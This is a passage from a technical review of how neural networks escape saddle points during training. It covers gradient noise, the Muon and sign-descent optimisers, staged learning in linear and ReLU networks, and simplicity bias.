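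In the experiments, the target matrix had singular values of 1, 0.7 and 0.4. SGD learned the modes in that order and still showed plateaus, but it took longer than gradient descent. The continuous model predicted the timing less reliably. In one comparison, SGD needed about 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous process needed about 30.

So gradient noise can trap training at a saddle according to one study and only slows it down according to another. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, provide an equation that connects the two. They also study aligned, balanced modes, but let the noise have an adjustable strength ζ. Near zero, the typical amplitude then changes as

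e^((2s − ηζ²)t).

The noise subtracts ηζ² from the growth rate, for the same reason the weight in the first example usually shrank. If s is below ηζ²/2, the mode shrinks towards zero and the network never learns it. Chen and colleagues call this stochastic collapse.

Near the saddle, the noise in Corlouer and colleagues' equation corresponds to ζ² = 2s² + σ² for mini-batches of one example. With exact targets and their default step size of 0.005, the growth rate of the strongest mode falls only from 2 to 1.99, and collapse would require a step size above 1. With target errors of standard deviation 10, however, the same step size would eliminate every mode weaker than about 0.25. The two studies therefore disagree mainly because Corlouer and colleagues assume small steps and use clean or nearly clean targets, while Ziyin and colleagues allow large steps and strong noise. This calculation treats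 each mode separately, so it leaves out the noise that one mode causes in another. That noise may explain part of the slowdown in the experiments.

The formula also explains why the modes keep their order despite the noise. With exact targets, the typical growth rate is 2s − 2ηs², which increases with s as long as s is below 1/(2η), or 100 at the default step size. When errors in the targets dominate the noise, the growth rate falls by about the same amount for every mode, so the strongest mode's relative advantage increases. For example, if ηζ²/2 is 0.25, modes with s = 1 and s = 0.7 typically grow as if their singular values were 0.75 and 0.45, and the ratio of the weaker to the stronger falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Individual runs can still differ widely from this because the noise also makes the amplitudes fluctuate.

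### Collapse onto smaller networks

Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to whole hidden units. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, they stay at zero after every mini-batch, provided the activation is zero at zero. If two units have identical weights, they stay identical after every mini-batch. In both cases the network is equivalent to a smaller one, and SGD cannot leave that state after reaching it exactly. Chen and colleagues prove that SGD is also drawn towards such a state from nearby if the noise increases fast enough with distance from the state to outweigh any downward curvature of the loss.

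In two image classifiers with GELU units, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, many layers ended training with large groups of units whose incoming and outgoing weights were almost identical. Larger step sizes usually left fewer distinct units, as the theory predicts. The effect of batch size was more complicated, and the ratio of step size to batch size, η/B, does not explain it. Both networks started from ordinary weights, so the experiments show units collapsing during training rather than a failure to leave the first saddle.

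Collapse can also prolong a later escape. Suppose a mode has s = 0.1 and ηζ²/2 = 0.25, so its typical amplitude shrinks as e^(−0.3t) and falls by a factor of about three million after 50 units of time. If the step size then drops tenfold, the mode grows again as e^(0.15t), but it needs 100 units to return to its earlier size. A long period of large steps therefore acts like a smaller initial scale for the weak modes. Chen and colleagues observed that the number of distinct units in their image classifiers kept falling long after the training loss levelled off. The networks that trained longest before the drop in step size also reached the highest test accuracy.

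### Muon removes the wait

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the optimiser Muon in 2024, and developers have since used it for large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Muon rescales the update of each weight matrix as a whole. If the gradient of a matrix has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, Muon replaces every nonzero singular value in S with one and moves the weights along UVᵀ. The practical version also averages gradients over recent steps (momentum) and only approximates UVᵀ. Most of the theory leaves out both the momentum and the approximation.

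Consider an aligned, balanced mode in a two-layer linear network, where each layer has strength √A. Gradient flow changes each strength at the rate √A·(s − A), which is tiny near the saddle. Muon keeps only the sign, so each strength changes at a constant speed. With a suitable unit of time, the amplitude therefore obeys

dA/dt = √A · sign(s − A),

as Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, derive for the full training set. The solution is √A = √A₀ + t/2 until A reaches s. The singular value determines where the growth stops, but has no effect on its speed.

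Starting from ε = 0.001, the modes with s = 2 and s = 1 have equal amplitudes until time 2.0, when the network has fully learned the weaker mode. It finishes learning the stronger mode at time 2.8. No direction dominates during the escape, and the modes finish in the opposite order from gradient flow.

The escape time also almost stops depending on ε. A strength that grows at constant speed takes only about 1% longer to reach 0.1 from 0.000001 than from 0.001. This remains true when three or more layers start small, because each layer's speed no longer depends on the size of the others.

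In *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) argue that when Muon starts from random weights, the singular vectors of the two layers first align with each other and with the target, and then all the modes grow at the same rate. Once the weights have aligned, Muon conserves a − b and follows parallel straight lines, whereas gradient flow conserves a² − b² and follows hyperbolas. Rhee and colleagues support this account with calculations in simple cases and with simulations, but do not prove it in general.

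Muon can also get stuck near zero. If a = −0.01 and b = 0.01, a step of size 0.02 takes the weights to 0.01 and −0.01, and the next step takes them back, so they never escape. Rhee and colleagues note that steps much smaller than the initial weights avoid this cycle. Late in training, fixed-size updates keep overshooting the solution, so the step size has to shrink for the weights to settle.

*To Use or not to Use Muon* tests whether features also appear together in nonlinear networks. Its first experiment trained a convolutional network on MNIST digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position revealed the label. With SGD, the network relied on the digit's shape for a long time before it started using the pixel. With Muon, it started using the pixel much earlier and in the end relied on it more than on the digit.

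In a second experiment, *To Use or not to Use Muon* describes a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through a shared hidden layer. Every input-output combination required the same underlying rank-four mapping, but training covered only some combinations. SGD found a hidden layer of rank close to four that also worked for the combinations left out of training. An idealised Muon, without momentum or approximation, fitted the training data equally well, but its hidden layer had a much higher rank and failed on the left-out combinations.

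### Small batches bring back an order

Jacobs and Burkholz argue that Muon learns modes in parallel when it computes gradients on the full training set, and that gradient noise can undo this. Their argument depends on how noise changes the average sign of the gradient. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 1. If the true gradient is 0.1, the noisy gradient is positive 54% of the time, so its average sign is 0.08. Doubling the true gradient to 0.2 doubles the average to 0.16. So when the noise is much larger than the gradient, the average update is proportional to the gradient again, and stronger modes grow faster. When the gradient is much larger than the noise, the sign is almost always correct and the modes grow in parallel.

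This works even near the saddle. In each layer's gradient, the signal and the noise are both proportional to the other layer's strength. Muon divides out this common factor, so the updates no longer shrink with the weights and the ratio of noise to signal stays the same.

Jacobs and Burkholz assume Gaussian noise that is equally strong in every mode and whose variance is proportional to the loss. In the limit of strong noise, and after another change in the unit of time, the average motion of a mode is

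dA/dt = √A · (s − A).

This equation again includes the size of the remaining error, but its dynamics are still far from gradient flow. From a very small start, √A grows as st/2, so a mode with twice the singular value has four times the amplitude. When the mode with s = 2 is half learned, the mode with s = 1 has reached 31% of its final amplitude. Jacobs and Burkholz note that the modes separate less clearly in this equation than in their small-batch simulations. They suggest that the noise model may be responsible, because real mini-batch noise is concentrated in a few directions.

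Depth makes the order sharper. With L layers, √A in the equation becomes A^(1 − 1/L), and A^(1/L) initially grows at a rate proportional to s. Doubling the singular value therefore multiplies the early amplitude by 2^L, about a million for 20 layers. This ratio does not depend on ε, unlike the lead under gradient flow.

Jacobs and Burkholz tested the argument at three scales:

- **Matrices.** Muon on the full data set learned the modes of a low-rank matrix together, while Muon with small batches learned them one after another. The difference persisted with momentum and over a range of step sizes.
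- **Vision transformers.** They trained DeiT-small, a transformer for images, on ImageNet with Muon. Smaller batches gave weight matrices with a lower effective rank, a measure of how many singular values contribute substantially. For the product of the query and key weights, the effective rank rose by about 42% from the smallest batch size to the largest.
- **Language models.** In a Llama model with 162 million parameters, making the batch four times larger raised the total effective rank by 0.6%. The increase was 0.3% when they scaled up the step size in proportion.

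The matrix experiments directly support the claim about order. The transformer experiments measure rank at the end of training, so they cannot show which features the networks learned first. The language model also saw the same amount of text at every batch size, so smaller batches meant more updates as well as more noise. Small batches do not always restore the order either. Both experiments in *To Use or not to Use Muon* used mini-batches without restoring it. Under Jacobs and Burkholz's theory, the noise in those experiments may have been too weak relative to the gradient.

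### Approximate Muon and the next saddle

Muon's approximation of UVᵀ can also preserve some of the order. It uses a fixed number of Newton–Schulz iterations, which take little compute and push singular values towards one. The cubic version first scales the gradient down to a length of at most one, and each iteration then turns a singular value σ into 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Values near one stay there, but a very small value grows only by a factor of 1.5 per iteration, so K iterations amplify it by (3/2)^K, or about 5 for K = 4.

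Long (2026), in *Finite Spectral Depth Controls Gaussian Entrance Rank*, works out the consequences for a network of quadratic units with outgoing weights fixed at one. One hidden unit starts at scale ε and all the others at the smaller scale ε^b, with b above 1. Because of the rescaling, the leading weight grows roughly in proportion to time t. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the two largest eigenvalues of the matrix that drives early growth in this network. While the component y along the second eigenvector is small, it obeys

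dy/dt ≈ (3/2)^K · (λ₂/λ₁) · y/t.

If y is about ε^b at time ε, then by time one it has reached about

ε^(b − (3/2)^K·λ₂/λ₁).

With K = 0 and b = 1, this reduces to the gradient-flow law ε^(1 − λ₂/λ₁). The K iterations multiply λ₂/λ₁ by (3/2)^K, and once this product exceeds b, the second direction escapes together with the first.

With K = 0, the update is the gradient divided by roughly its own length. Long shows that the weights then follow the same path as under gradient flow, but with different timing. Rescaling the whole gradient therefore removes the long wait at zero, but only amplifying small singular values changes which directions escape.

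Long's worked example has eigenvalues 3, 2 and 1, with b = 1.25. One direction escapes for K = 0 or 1, two for K = 2 or 3, and all three for K of 4 or more. After leaving zero, gradient flow approaches a second saddle, where the network has learned only the first direction and the loss is 0.32, compared with a minimum of 0.17. The approximate optimiser also approaches this saddle for K up to 3. When K is 2 or 3, the second direction escapes but fades again on this data set. With K of 4 or more, training avoids the saddle. Simulations from 32 random starts, with ε from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻¹⁵, agreed with these predictions.

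The proof for other data sets needs an extra condition on the saddles and a large enough K. It also relies on the two different starting scales, and Long leaves the usual case of equal scales open. The model has no mini-batch noise or momentum, so the threshold of four iterations does not directly apply to Muon as practitioners use it.

### Sign descent and Adam

Adam, the most common optimiser for large networks before Muon, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's typical size. Without the averaging, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by a fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss. For the two-weight network, sign descent is the same as idealised Muon, so it also removes the plateau. The two methods differ for a general weight matrix, because sign descent equalises the sizes of the update's entries rather than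 its singular values. Modes then grow at equal rates only if each one corresponds to its own set of weights.

Jacobs and Burkholz studied such a case, a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of L weights. With strong gradient noise and a very small, balanced start, sign descent selects the solution with the smallest sum of |βᵢ|^(1 + 1/L). In the earlier example with the single constraint 2β₁ + β₂ = 2, this gives (0.89, 0.22) for two layers, while gradient flow approaches (1, 0). With 20 layers, the second coefficient falls to about one millionth. In a 20-layer simulation, noisy sign descent recovered a target with five nonzero coefficients. Without noise, it reached a low training loss, but its solution had many nonzero coefficients and was far from the target.

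The evidence for Adam itself is experimental. Ziyin and colleagues found that Adam converged to low-rank saddles over a range of step sizes and noise levels similar to the range for SGD.

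## In what sense are the features learned first simple, and is that an advantage?

After the strongest direction has grown, gradient descent often arrives near another saddle, where the weights for the next direction are still tiny, and begins a second escape. If this repeats until the network fits its data, the bias of the first escape applies throughout training. At each stage, the network computes a function that a much smaller network could compute.

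### Small networks inside a large one

Zhang and colleagues explain the repetition by showing that a wide network contains the stationary points of every narrower network of the same design. Suppose a network with one hidden unit has trained until its gradient is zero. Suppose we then replace the unit with two copies that have the same incoming weights, and split its outgoing weight v into 0.3v and 0.7v. The network still computes the same function, so its errors are unchanged. The slope of the loss with respect to each outgoing weight equals the old slope, and the slopes with respect to the two copies' incoming weights are 0.3 and 0.7 times the old ones. The old slopes were all zero, so the new ones are too, and the larger network is also at a stationary point. Zhang and colleagues call this an embedded fixed point.

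Adding a unit whose weights are all zero also works, provided it outputs zero. Fukumizu and Amari described these two constructions in 2000. Zhang and colleagues add two more. With ReLU units, the copy can be a rescaled version of the original, and with linear units, the new unit can be any combination of the existing ones. The saddles that training visits from small weights have zero units, rescaled copies or combinations, rather than exact copies.

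Invariant manifolds connect these points. An invariant manifold is a set of weights that gradient flow never leaves. Identical units stay identical and zero units stay at zero under both gradient flow and SGD. Under gradient flow, ReLU units with proportional weights also stay proportional, and linear units that are combinations of one another remain so. On such a manifold, we could delete the redundant units, adjust the rest and keep the same function. The effective width is the number of units left.

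Each round of staged learning starts near a saddle of effective width h. If one new unit or direction outgrows the others, the weights move close to a manifold of effective width h + 1. The network then approaches the best function it can find at that width, which is usually a saddle of the full network. The weights were never exactly on the manifold, so the small remaining components start to grow, and the next round begins.

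Zhang and colleagues measure simplicity by effective width, which is the rank of a linear network, the number of kinks in a ReLU network's function, the number of kernels (small filters that slide across an image) in a convolutional network, or the number of heads in an attention layer. How simple a function is by this measure depends on the architecture. For example, a single quadratic unit can compute x², while a ReLU network needs many kinks to approximate it.

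Effective width also does not measure how complicated each feature looks. Suppose a linear network receives x and cos(10x) as two uncorrelated inputs, each scaled to a mean square of one, and its targets are y₁ = 3cos(10x) and y₂ = x. It learns the rapidly oscillating cos(10x) before x, because the cos(10x) mode has singular value 3 and the x mode has singular value 1.

Tanh networks need not follow the pattern after their first escape, in which all the units line up along one direction, as in a linear network. Doubling a tanh unit's incoming weights doubles its input, which nearly doubles its output when the input goes from 0.1 to 0.2 but raises it by only 27% when the input goes from 1 to 2. Units with proportional weights therefore compute different functions once their weights grow, and no single unit can replace them. Their weights are not on a manifold of effective width one, so nothing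 guides them towards a saddle of that width. The theory therefore predicts the first escape of a tanh network but not the rest of the sequence.

The embedded points and manifolds exist in deep networks too, but Zhang and colleagues leave open which layers gain units at each stage. They also don't know whether their list of stationary points is complete. If it were, the network would compute the same function as a smaller network at every plateau.

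### Growing one rank at a time

Li and colleagues turned this picture into an algorithm, greedy low-rank learning, for fitting a matrix of the form UUᵀ. The algorithm adds a column of tiny entries to U in the direction along which the loss falls fastest, then runs gradient descent on all the columns until it stops making progress. If the loss is still above its minimum, it adds another column and repeats the process.

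Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow on a full-sized U follows the first round as the initial scale goes to zero, provided the fastest direction is unique. For later rounds, they had to assume that the flow reaches each saddle with enough of its small remaining weight along the next direction. Jacot and colleagues conjectured a similar sequence for deep linear networks and showed one example, in which a four-layer network passed three plateaus while filling in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank three. They proved only the path from the first saddle to the second, but their proof does not require balanced starting weights, unlike the result of Li and colleagues for deep networks.

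A low-rank matrix can still have a large norm. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow from tiny weights finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. Li and colleagues refuted this with a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix in which only three entries and their mirror images are known: 1 in position (1, 3), and 100 in positions (1, 4) and (2, 3). The remaining entries can be filled in to give a rank-two matrix with nuclear norm 400 or a rank-one matrix with nuclear norm 20,002, and gradient flow finds the rank-one matrix.

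### Features that appear and disappear

The whole sequence of saddles is known for diagonal linear networks, which give each input its own pair of weights, so that f(x) = Σ uᵢvᵢxᵢ. Their coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ follow the same path as the coefficients in Woodworth and colleagues' difference-of-squares model. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves that the coefficients jump from one saddle to the next as the initial scale α goes to zero, and gives an algorithm that computes every saddle and jump time.

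For each coefficient, the algorithm keeps a running total sᵢ of the negative gradient of the loss with respect to βᵢ, with time measured in units of log(1/α). The total stays between −1 and 1. A coefficient can be positive only while its total is 1, and negative only while its total is −1. When the total is strictly between these values, the weights are still too small to matter, and the total measures how far they have grown on a logarithmic scale.

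Take two inputs with variances 1 and 0.1 and covariance 0.2, and let the true coefficients be (−0.2, 2). The network visits the same saddles as in one of Pesme and Flammarion's examples:

| Time ÷ log(1/α) | Coefficients | Totals at the end of the stage | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.8) | 0.14 |
| 5 to 6.7 | (0.2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.12 |
| 6.7 to 23.3 | (0, 1.6) | (−1, 1) | 0.012 |
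| after 23.3 | (−0.2, 2) | (−1, 1) | 0 |

At time 6.7, the second coefficient can start to grow. The best fit would now have a negative first coefficient, but u² − v² stays constant, so the first pair of weights would have to return to its tiny starting size before the product could change sign. The network instead reaches (0, 1.6), the best fit with neither coefficient below zero. The first feature learned disappears, and returns with the opposite sign only after its total has fallen from 1 to −1.

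A greedy rule that activates the most promising coefficient and then refits freely would have gone straight from (0.2, 0) to the solution. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this rule, which follows the most negative curvature, corresponds to orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical method that does not always find the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Gradient flow reaches that solution in this limit.

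The totals also act as a memory of earlier slopes. A coefficient with a total of 0.9 and a slope of 0.1 activates after one unit of time, while a coefficient with a total of zero and a slope of 0.5 needs two units, despite its steeper slope. Greedy low-rank learning has no such memory, probably because matrices can rotate. At a new saddle, the steepest direction usually overlaps with all the small directions left over from the previous saddle, so it starts with part of the largest of them. In a diagonal network, each coefficient instead keeps its own weights.

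These complications disappear when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the target is sparse, with coefficients that differ enough in size. The coefficients then appear in order from largest to smallest in magnitude, the i-th at a time of about 1/|βᵢ|, and none drops out.

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to networks with three or more layers. In these networks, the time a coefficient takes to activate is a distance divided by a speed. The speed is the slope of the loss, and the distance depends on the coefficient's starting weights. Doubling all of these starting weights in a three-layer network halves the distance. The final solution minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, each multiplied by its coefficient's distance, so the random start influences which features the network uses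 even in the limit of small starting weights.

In a problem with four coefficients and two training examples, equal weights give β₃ = 1.43 and β₄ = −0.20, with the others at zero. Halving the weight on the first coefficient gives β₁ = 1 and β₄ = −0.71, so the solution still uses two features but replaces the third with the first.

Zhao and colleagues started from weights of about 10⁻⁶⁰ and needed high-precision arithmetic to approximate the limit in a simulation, so the exact sequence is at best a guide to ordinary training.

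### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proposes one algorithm for many two-layer networks. It divides the hidden units into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones, which determine the output. Let κ be the number of trainable factors in a unit's leading term. This number is two for linear and ReLU units, and three for quadratic units with trained outgoing weights.

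1. Make every unit dormant, so that the remaining error is the whole target.
2. For each dormant unit, define its utility as the average of the remaining error times the unit's output, with the unit's weights scaled to length one. Let the direction of those weights move uphill on the utility, and keep a running total of κ times the utility.
3. Activate the first unit whose total reaches its threshold. For a starting length ε, the threshold is log(1/ε) if κ = 2 and 1/ε − 1 if κ = 3. This is when the unit's weights would reach length one. Record the lengths and directions of the other dormant units.
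4. Run gradient flow on the active units alone until the loss stops falling. If a unit returns to zero on the way, make it dormant again.
5. Recompute the remaining error and go back to step 2, with the dormant units where they were. Stop when no dormant units are left or the network has reached a local minimum.

Step 2 happens during a plateau, and step 4 is the sudden drop that follows. The two thresholds in step 3 correspond to the logarithmic and power-law escape times.

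Kunin and colleagues prove that for diagonal networks, as α goes to zero, their algorithm gives the same sequence as Pesme and Flammarion's. For fully connected linear networks, they have to track directions instead of units, because the units share each direction. Their result for these networks is a conjecture, which agrees with greedy low-rank learning and with simulations. There is no general proof that gradient flow follows the algorithm.

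They also apply it to modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. With 20 numbers, 15 + 8 gives 3. The network receives two numbers, a and b, as copies of a fixed 20-entry template shifted by a and b places, and must output the template shifted by a + b places. Any template is a sum of waves of different frequencies. A network of quadratic units learns these waves one after another, starting with the one with the largest amplitude.

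In one simulation, the template had three waves with amplitudes in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The network learned them from largest to smallest, and the first wave accounted for 76% of the initial loss. The estimated time before the network learns a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's amplitude, so a wave with half the amplitude takes about eight times as long to grow from the same starting size.

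The order in which the network learns frequencies depends on their amplitudes, so a network trained on a template with a strong high frequency would learn that frequency first. The standard encoding, which represents each number by a single 1 among zeros, contains every frequency at equal strength, so the order would depend on the starting weights instead.

### Strong features or simple ones?

People use "simplicity bias" for three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that networks learn simple features first, that training stops at a simple solution, and that the simple solution works well on new data.

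There is good evidence that the features learned first are simple in the sense of using few effective units. Starting from small weights, linear networks, ReLU networks and linear attention all add units or directions in stages, and for diagonal networks the full sequence follows from a theorem. But effective width is a poor guide to which feature is learned first. That depends mainly on how strongly each feature correlates with the remaining error, as the cosine and modular addition examples show. Strongly correlated features are often simple by other standards too, but this is a property of the data. The number of active features also doesn't always rise from one stage to the next, as the table of saddles shows, and idealised Muon can learn all the features together.

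### Training that stops before fitting the data

Linear networks give little support to the second claim. Li and colleagues prove that, for the model UUᵀ with square U and a smooth convex loss, every stationary point is either a strict saddle or a global minimum, so gradient flow from a random start almost surely does not end at a saddle. Training pauses at low-rank solutions but ends at one only if it minimises the loss.

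ReLU networks can stop earlier. In the alignment failures described above, all the units turn to one direction and the network cannot fit three points. *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) shows that the same mechanism can help when the targets are noisy.

One analysis assumes targets of the form y = β·x plus random noise, and inputs whose distribution is symmetric about zero. Early in training, each unit turns according to D(w), the average of target times input over the inputs that activate it. With unlimited data, symmetry makes this average the same for every unit, because each unit is active on half of the inputs. Units with positive outgoing weights therefore turn toward one direction, and those with negative outgoing weights turn toward the opposite one. With n examples in d dimensions, D(w) differs from its unlimited-data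 value by about √(d·log n/n), so a large training set produces nearly the same two directions.

The positive units then fit the examples on one side of the plane β·x = 0 by least squares, and the negative units fit those on the other side. The resulting function is almost linear, and training stops there. Under the paper's assumptions, this happens for any number of hidden units once n exceeds a threshold of order d³·log d. The network has enough units to fit the noise, but none of them point in the directions needed to do so.

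In an experiment with five input dimensions and 10,000 hidden units, the threshold was around 3,000 examples, far below the network's 60,000 weights. With fewer examples, the network fitted all the targets, noise included, and its test loss was well above that of least squares. Above the threshold, its test loss came close to the noise level. The share of units closely aligned with the least-squares direction rose from 31% with 500 examples to 91% with 5,000.

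The theorem requires a special initialization and excludes inputs close to the plane β·x = 0, but the experiment used ordinary Gaussian inputs and starting weights. A few units then did not align and fitted some of the noise, with little effect on the test loss. Further experiments with GELU units, Adam and a more complex target gave similar results. Qiao and colleagues had proposed instead that networks fail to fit noisy data because large gradient steps make solutions that fit it unstable. Boursier and Flammarion found that very small steps did not make networks fit the noisy data in their setting, so step size cannot be the whole explanation.

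Below the threshold, training did fit all the data, so the second claim holds only under some conditions. For instance, when the inputs are mutually perpendicular, the number of possible resting directions grows as 2ⁿ, and the units can keep many more directions.

### When the simple feature is the wrong one

Whether a simple solution generalises depends on whether the target is simple in the same sense. Small weights help when the target is sparse or has low rank, and stopping at a straight line helps when the true relation is linear. In the 4 × 4 example, gradient flow would fill in the matrix incorrectly if the true matrix were the rank-two one with the smaller norm.

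The best-known evidence of harm comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). They stacked an MNIST digit (zero or one) above a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck. In training, the digit and the vehicle both predicted the label. The networks classified such images almost perfectly. When they shuffled the digits between test images, accuracy fell to chance, but shuffling the vehicles made no difference. The networks had relied entirely on the digit, although the photographs alone were enough to predict most labels.

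Relying on one simple feature makes a network fragile. The network fails if that feature is spurious, meaning it stops predicting the label outside the training data. Small changes to the input are also more likely to cause a misclassification, since the whole decision depends on that feature.

The theory of small starting weights suggests how this happens. Suppose the target y is 1 or −1, and two inputs equal 2y and y, so either one determines the answer. A diagonal network fits the data with the first coefficient alone, as in the earlier example with inputs (2, 1). A fully connected linear network with one output aligns its weights with (2, 1), so a fifth of its output comes from the second input. The architecture therefore affects how heavily the network relies on the first input. But Shah and colleagues used ordinary starting weights, so their results don't show that escape from the saddle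 at zero was the cause.

Later work qualifies the finding. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks that rely on a spurious feature often still encode the useful one in their hidden layers. Retraining only the last layer, on data in which the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, recovered much of the lost accuracy. In those cases the network had learned both features but given the spurious one too much weight.

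Tsoy and Konstantinov suggest, based on their analysis of XOR-like data, that the bias towards a few directions gets stronger late in training. They therefore expected networks from the middle of training to adapt better to new tasks than networks trained to a very small loss, and experiments on the same kind of stacked images supported this.

### Is it the path or the architecture?

Training might not need to follow a particular path to reach a simple solution. If we draw a network's weights at random, some functions come up far more often than others, and in many architectures the common ones are simple. These probabilities are the architecture's prior over functions. If the prior strongly favours simple functions, almost any method that fits the data will tend to find one.

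In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) compared how often SGD finds a given function with the estimated probability that random weights produce it, given that they fit the training data. The two agreed closely, and the paper concludes that the prior over functions given by random weights is the main reason networks generalise. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until a network fit a small training set. These networks did about as well on new data as networks trained by gradient descent.

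However, the prior does not always favour simple functions. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues examined untrained networks and found that this preference depends on components such as ReLU units, residual connections and normalisation layers. With other activations, random networks can favour complex functions.

We often cannot distinguish the two explanations from the final solution alone. For example, suppose we draw the weights of a two-layer diagonal network from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ and keep only the draws that fit the data. When σ is small, draws with a large sum of squared weights are very rare. Each coefficient βᵢ is a product uᵢvᵢ, which requires uᵢ² + vᵢ² ≥ 2|βᵢ|, so the remaining draws concentrate on the solution with the smallest sum of |βᵢ| as σ shrinks. Gradient flow from small weights reaches the same solution.

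The 4 × 4 matrix does separate them. For the model UUᵀ, the sum of squared weights equals the nuclear norm. As σ shrinks, random draws that fit the known entries therefore concentrate on the rank-two matrix with norm 400. Gradient flow instead goes to the rank-one matrix with norm 20,002, so in this case the low rank comes from the path it takes.

Experiments can also hold the architecture fixed and change only the method of training. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared SGD-trained networks with randomly drawn networks that fitted the same small training sets. Wider networks generalised better only when trained with SGD, so the benefit came from training. Deeper networks generalised worse by about the same amount in both cases, which suggests that the architecture was the cause. The path taken during training also mattered for the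 linear networks that found a shared rank-four mapping with SGD but not with idealised Muon.

The prior also doesn't explain the order in which features appear or the length of the plateaus. Sampling among networks that fit the data can't explain why Boursier and Flammarion's networks stop without fitting it. The architecture is a more plausible explanation for why networks that do fit their data generalise, but direct tests of this have to be small. If random networks matched each binary label independently with probability one half, finding one that fit 30 examples would take about a billion draws.

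## Is this seen in networks trained in practice?

Plateaus, early alignment and features that arrive in stages all appear in realistic image classifiers, self-supervised networks and transformers. They are clearest when researchers shrink the starting weights or the network's output. With ordinary settings they are fainter, and it is harder to tell whether an escape from the saddle at zero caused them.

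### Image classifiers that start closer to zero

In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test. They divided each network's output by a constant γ, which they varied from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵, and subtracted the initial output so that every network's output started at zero. They used SGD to train fully connected networks, convolutional networks, ResNet-18s and vision transformers. The data were enlarged versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and TinyImageNet photographs with random rotations and crops. Constantly supplying new or altered images kept overfitting from affecting the results.

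Making γ large is another way to start near zero. In a chain of L equal weights w that start at 1, the output is (w^L − 1)/γ. Setting v = w/γ^(1/L) turns the output into v^L − 1/γ, with v starting at γ^(−1/L). For large γ, this is the familiar chain of small weights with ε = γ^(−1/L). With three or more layers, the loss should stay flat for a number of steps proportional to γ/η, where η is the step size. With two layers, the number of steps has an extra factor of log γ.

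A larger γ also allows larger steps. Atanasov and colleagues found that η can grow as γ^(2/L) before training becomes unstable, which makes up for part of the delay. The last two columns show the chain's predictions for a γ 100 times larger.

| Layers | ε equivalent to γ = 10,000 | Wait at the same step size | Wait if η grows as γ^(2/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | more than 100 times as long | longer by a fixed number of steps |
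| 3 | 0.05 | 100 times as long | 4.6 times as long |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 times as long | 10 times as long |

As the chain predicts, the loss of real networks at large γ stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, sometimes in several drops. A vision transformer trained on TinyImageNet passed two more plateaus after its first drop. When Atanasov and colleagues plotted the loss against ηt/γ, where t is the number of training steps, the early parts of the curves for different large γ coincided. This is strong evidence for the delay law, because the prediction comes from a model with a single weight but also holds in networks with many nonlinear layers.

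The hidden layers also aligned with the labels before the loss fell. These experiments used ordinary images, whereas the original experiments on silent alignment used small, whitened data sets. In a convolutional network, the early rise in alignment was slight but visible. When the loss dropped at the end of the plateau, its largest curvature rose sharply to about 2/η, which is roughly the limit for gradient descent to remain stable at step size η.

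Given enough training, networks with large γ matched or beat the test accuracy of networks with γ = 1, although the gains levelled off. Networks with the largest γ were sometimes still on the plateau when training ended. Petrini and colleagues found in 2022 that strong feature learning reduced accuracy, but their networks reused a fixed training set. Starting near the saddle can therefore be sensible in practice when data are plentiful, but the long plateaus occur at values of γ far above 1.

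### Self-supervised networks

Self-supervised learning trains a network without labels. In one common form, the network learns to give two random crops of the same image similar outputs, called embeddings, while keeping the embeddings of different images varied. Simon, Knutins and colleagues found in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) that networks trained this way learn their embeddings one dimension at a time.

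They began with a model that has only one layer of weights, W. A simplified version of a loss called Barlow Twins then becomes

L = Σⱼ (1 − gⱼsⱼ²)²,

where gⱼ measures how strongly the two crops agree along direction j, and sⱼ is the size of the weights along it. Multiplying out a single term gives 1 − 2gs² + g²s⁴, which has the same shape as the loss of the two-weight network along a = b. The saddle at zero comes from the loss function here, because the loss compares two embeddings and each of them contains W. From a small start, direction j stays negligible until about time log(1/(gⱼsⱼ(0)²))/(8gⱼ) and then grows quickly, lowering the loss by one. A direction with half the agreement takes about twice as long.

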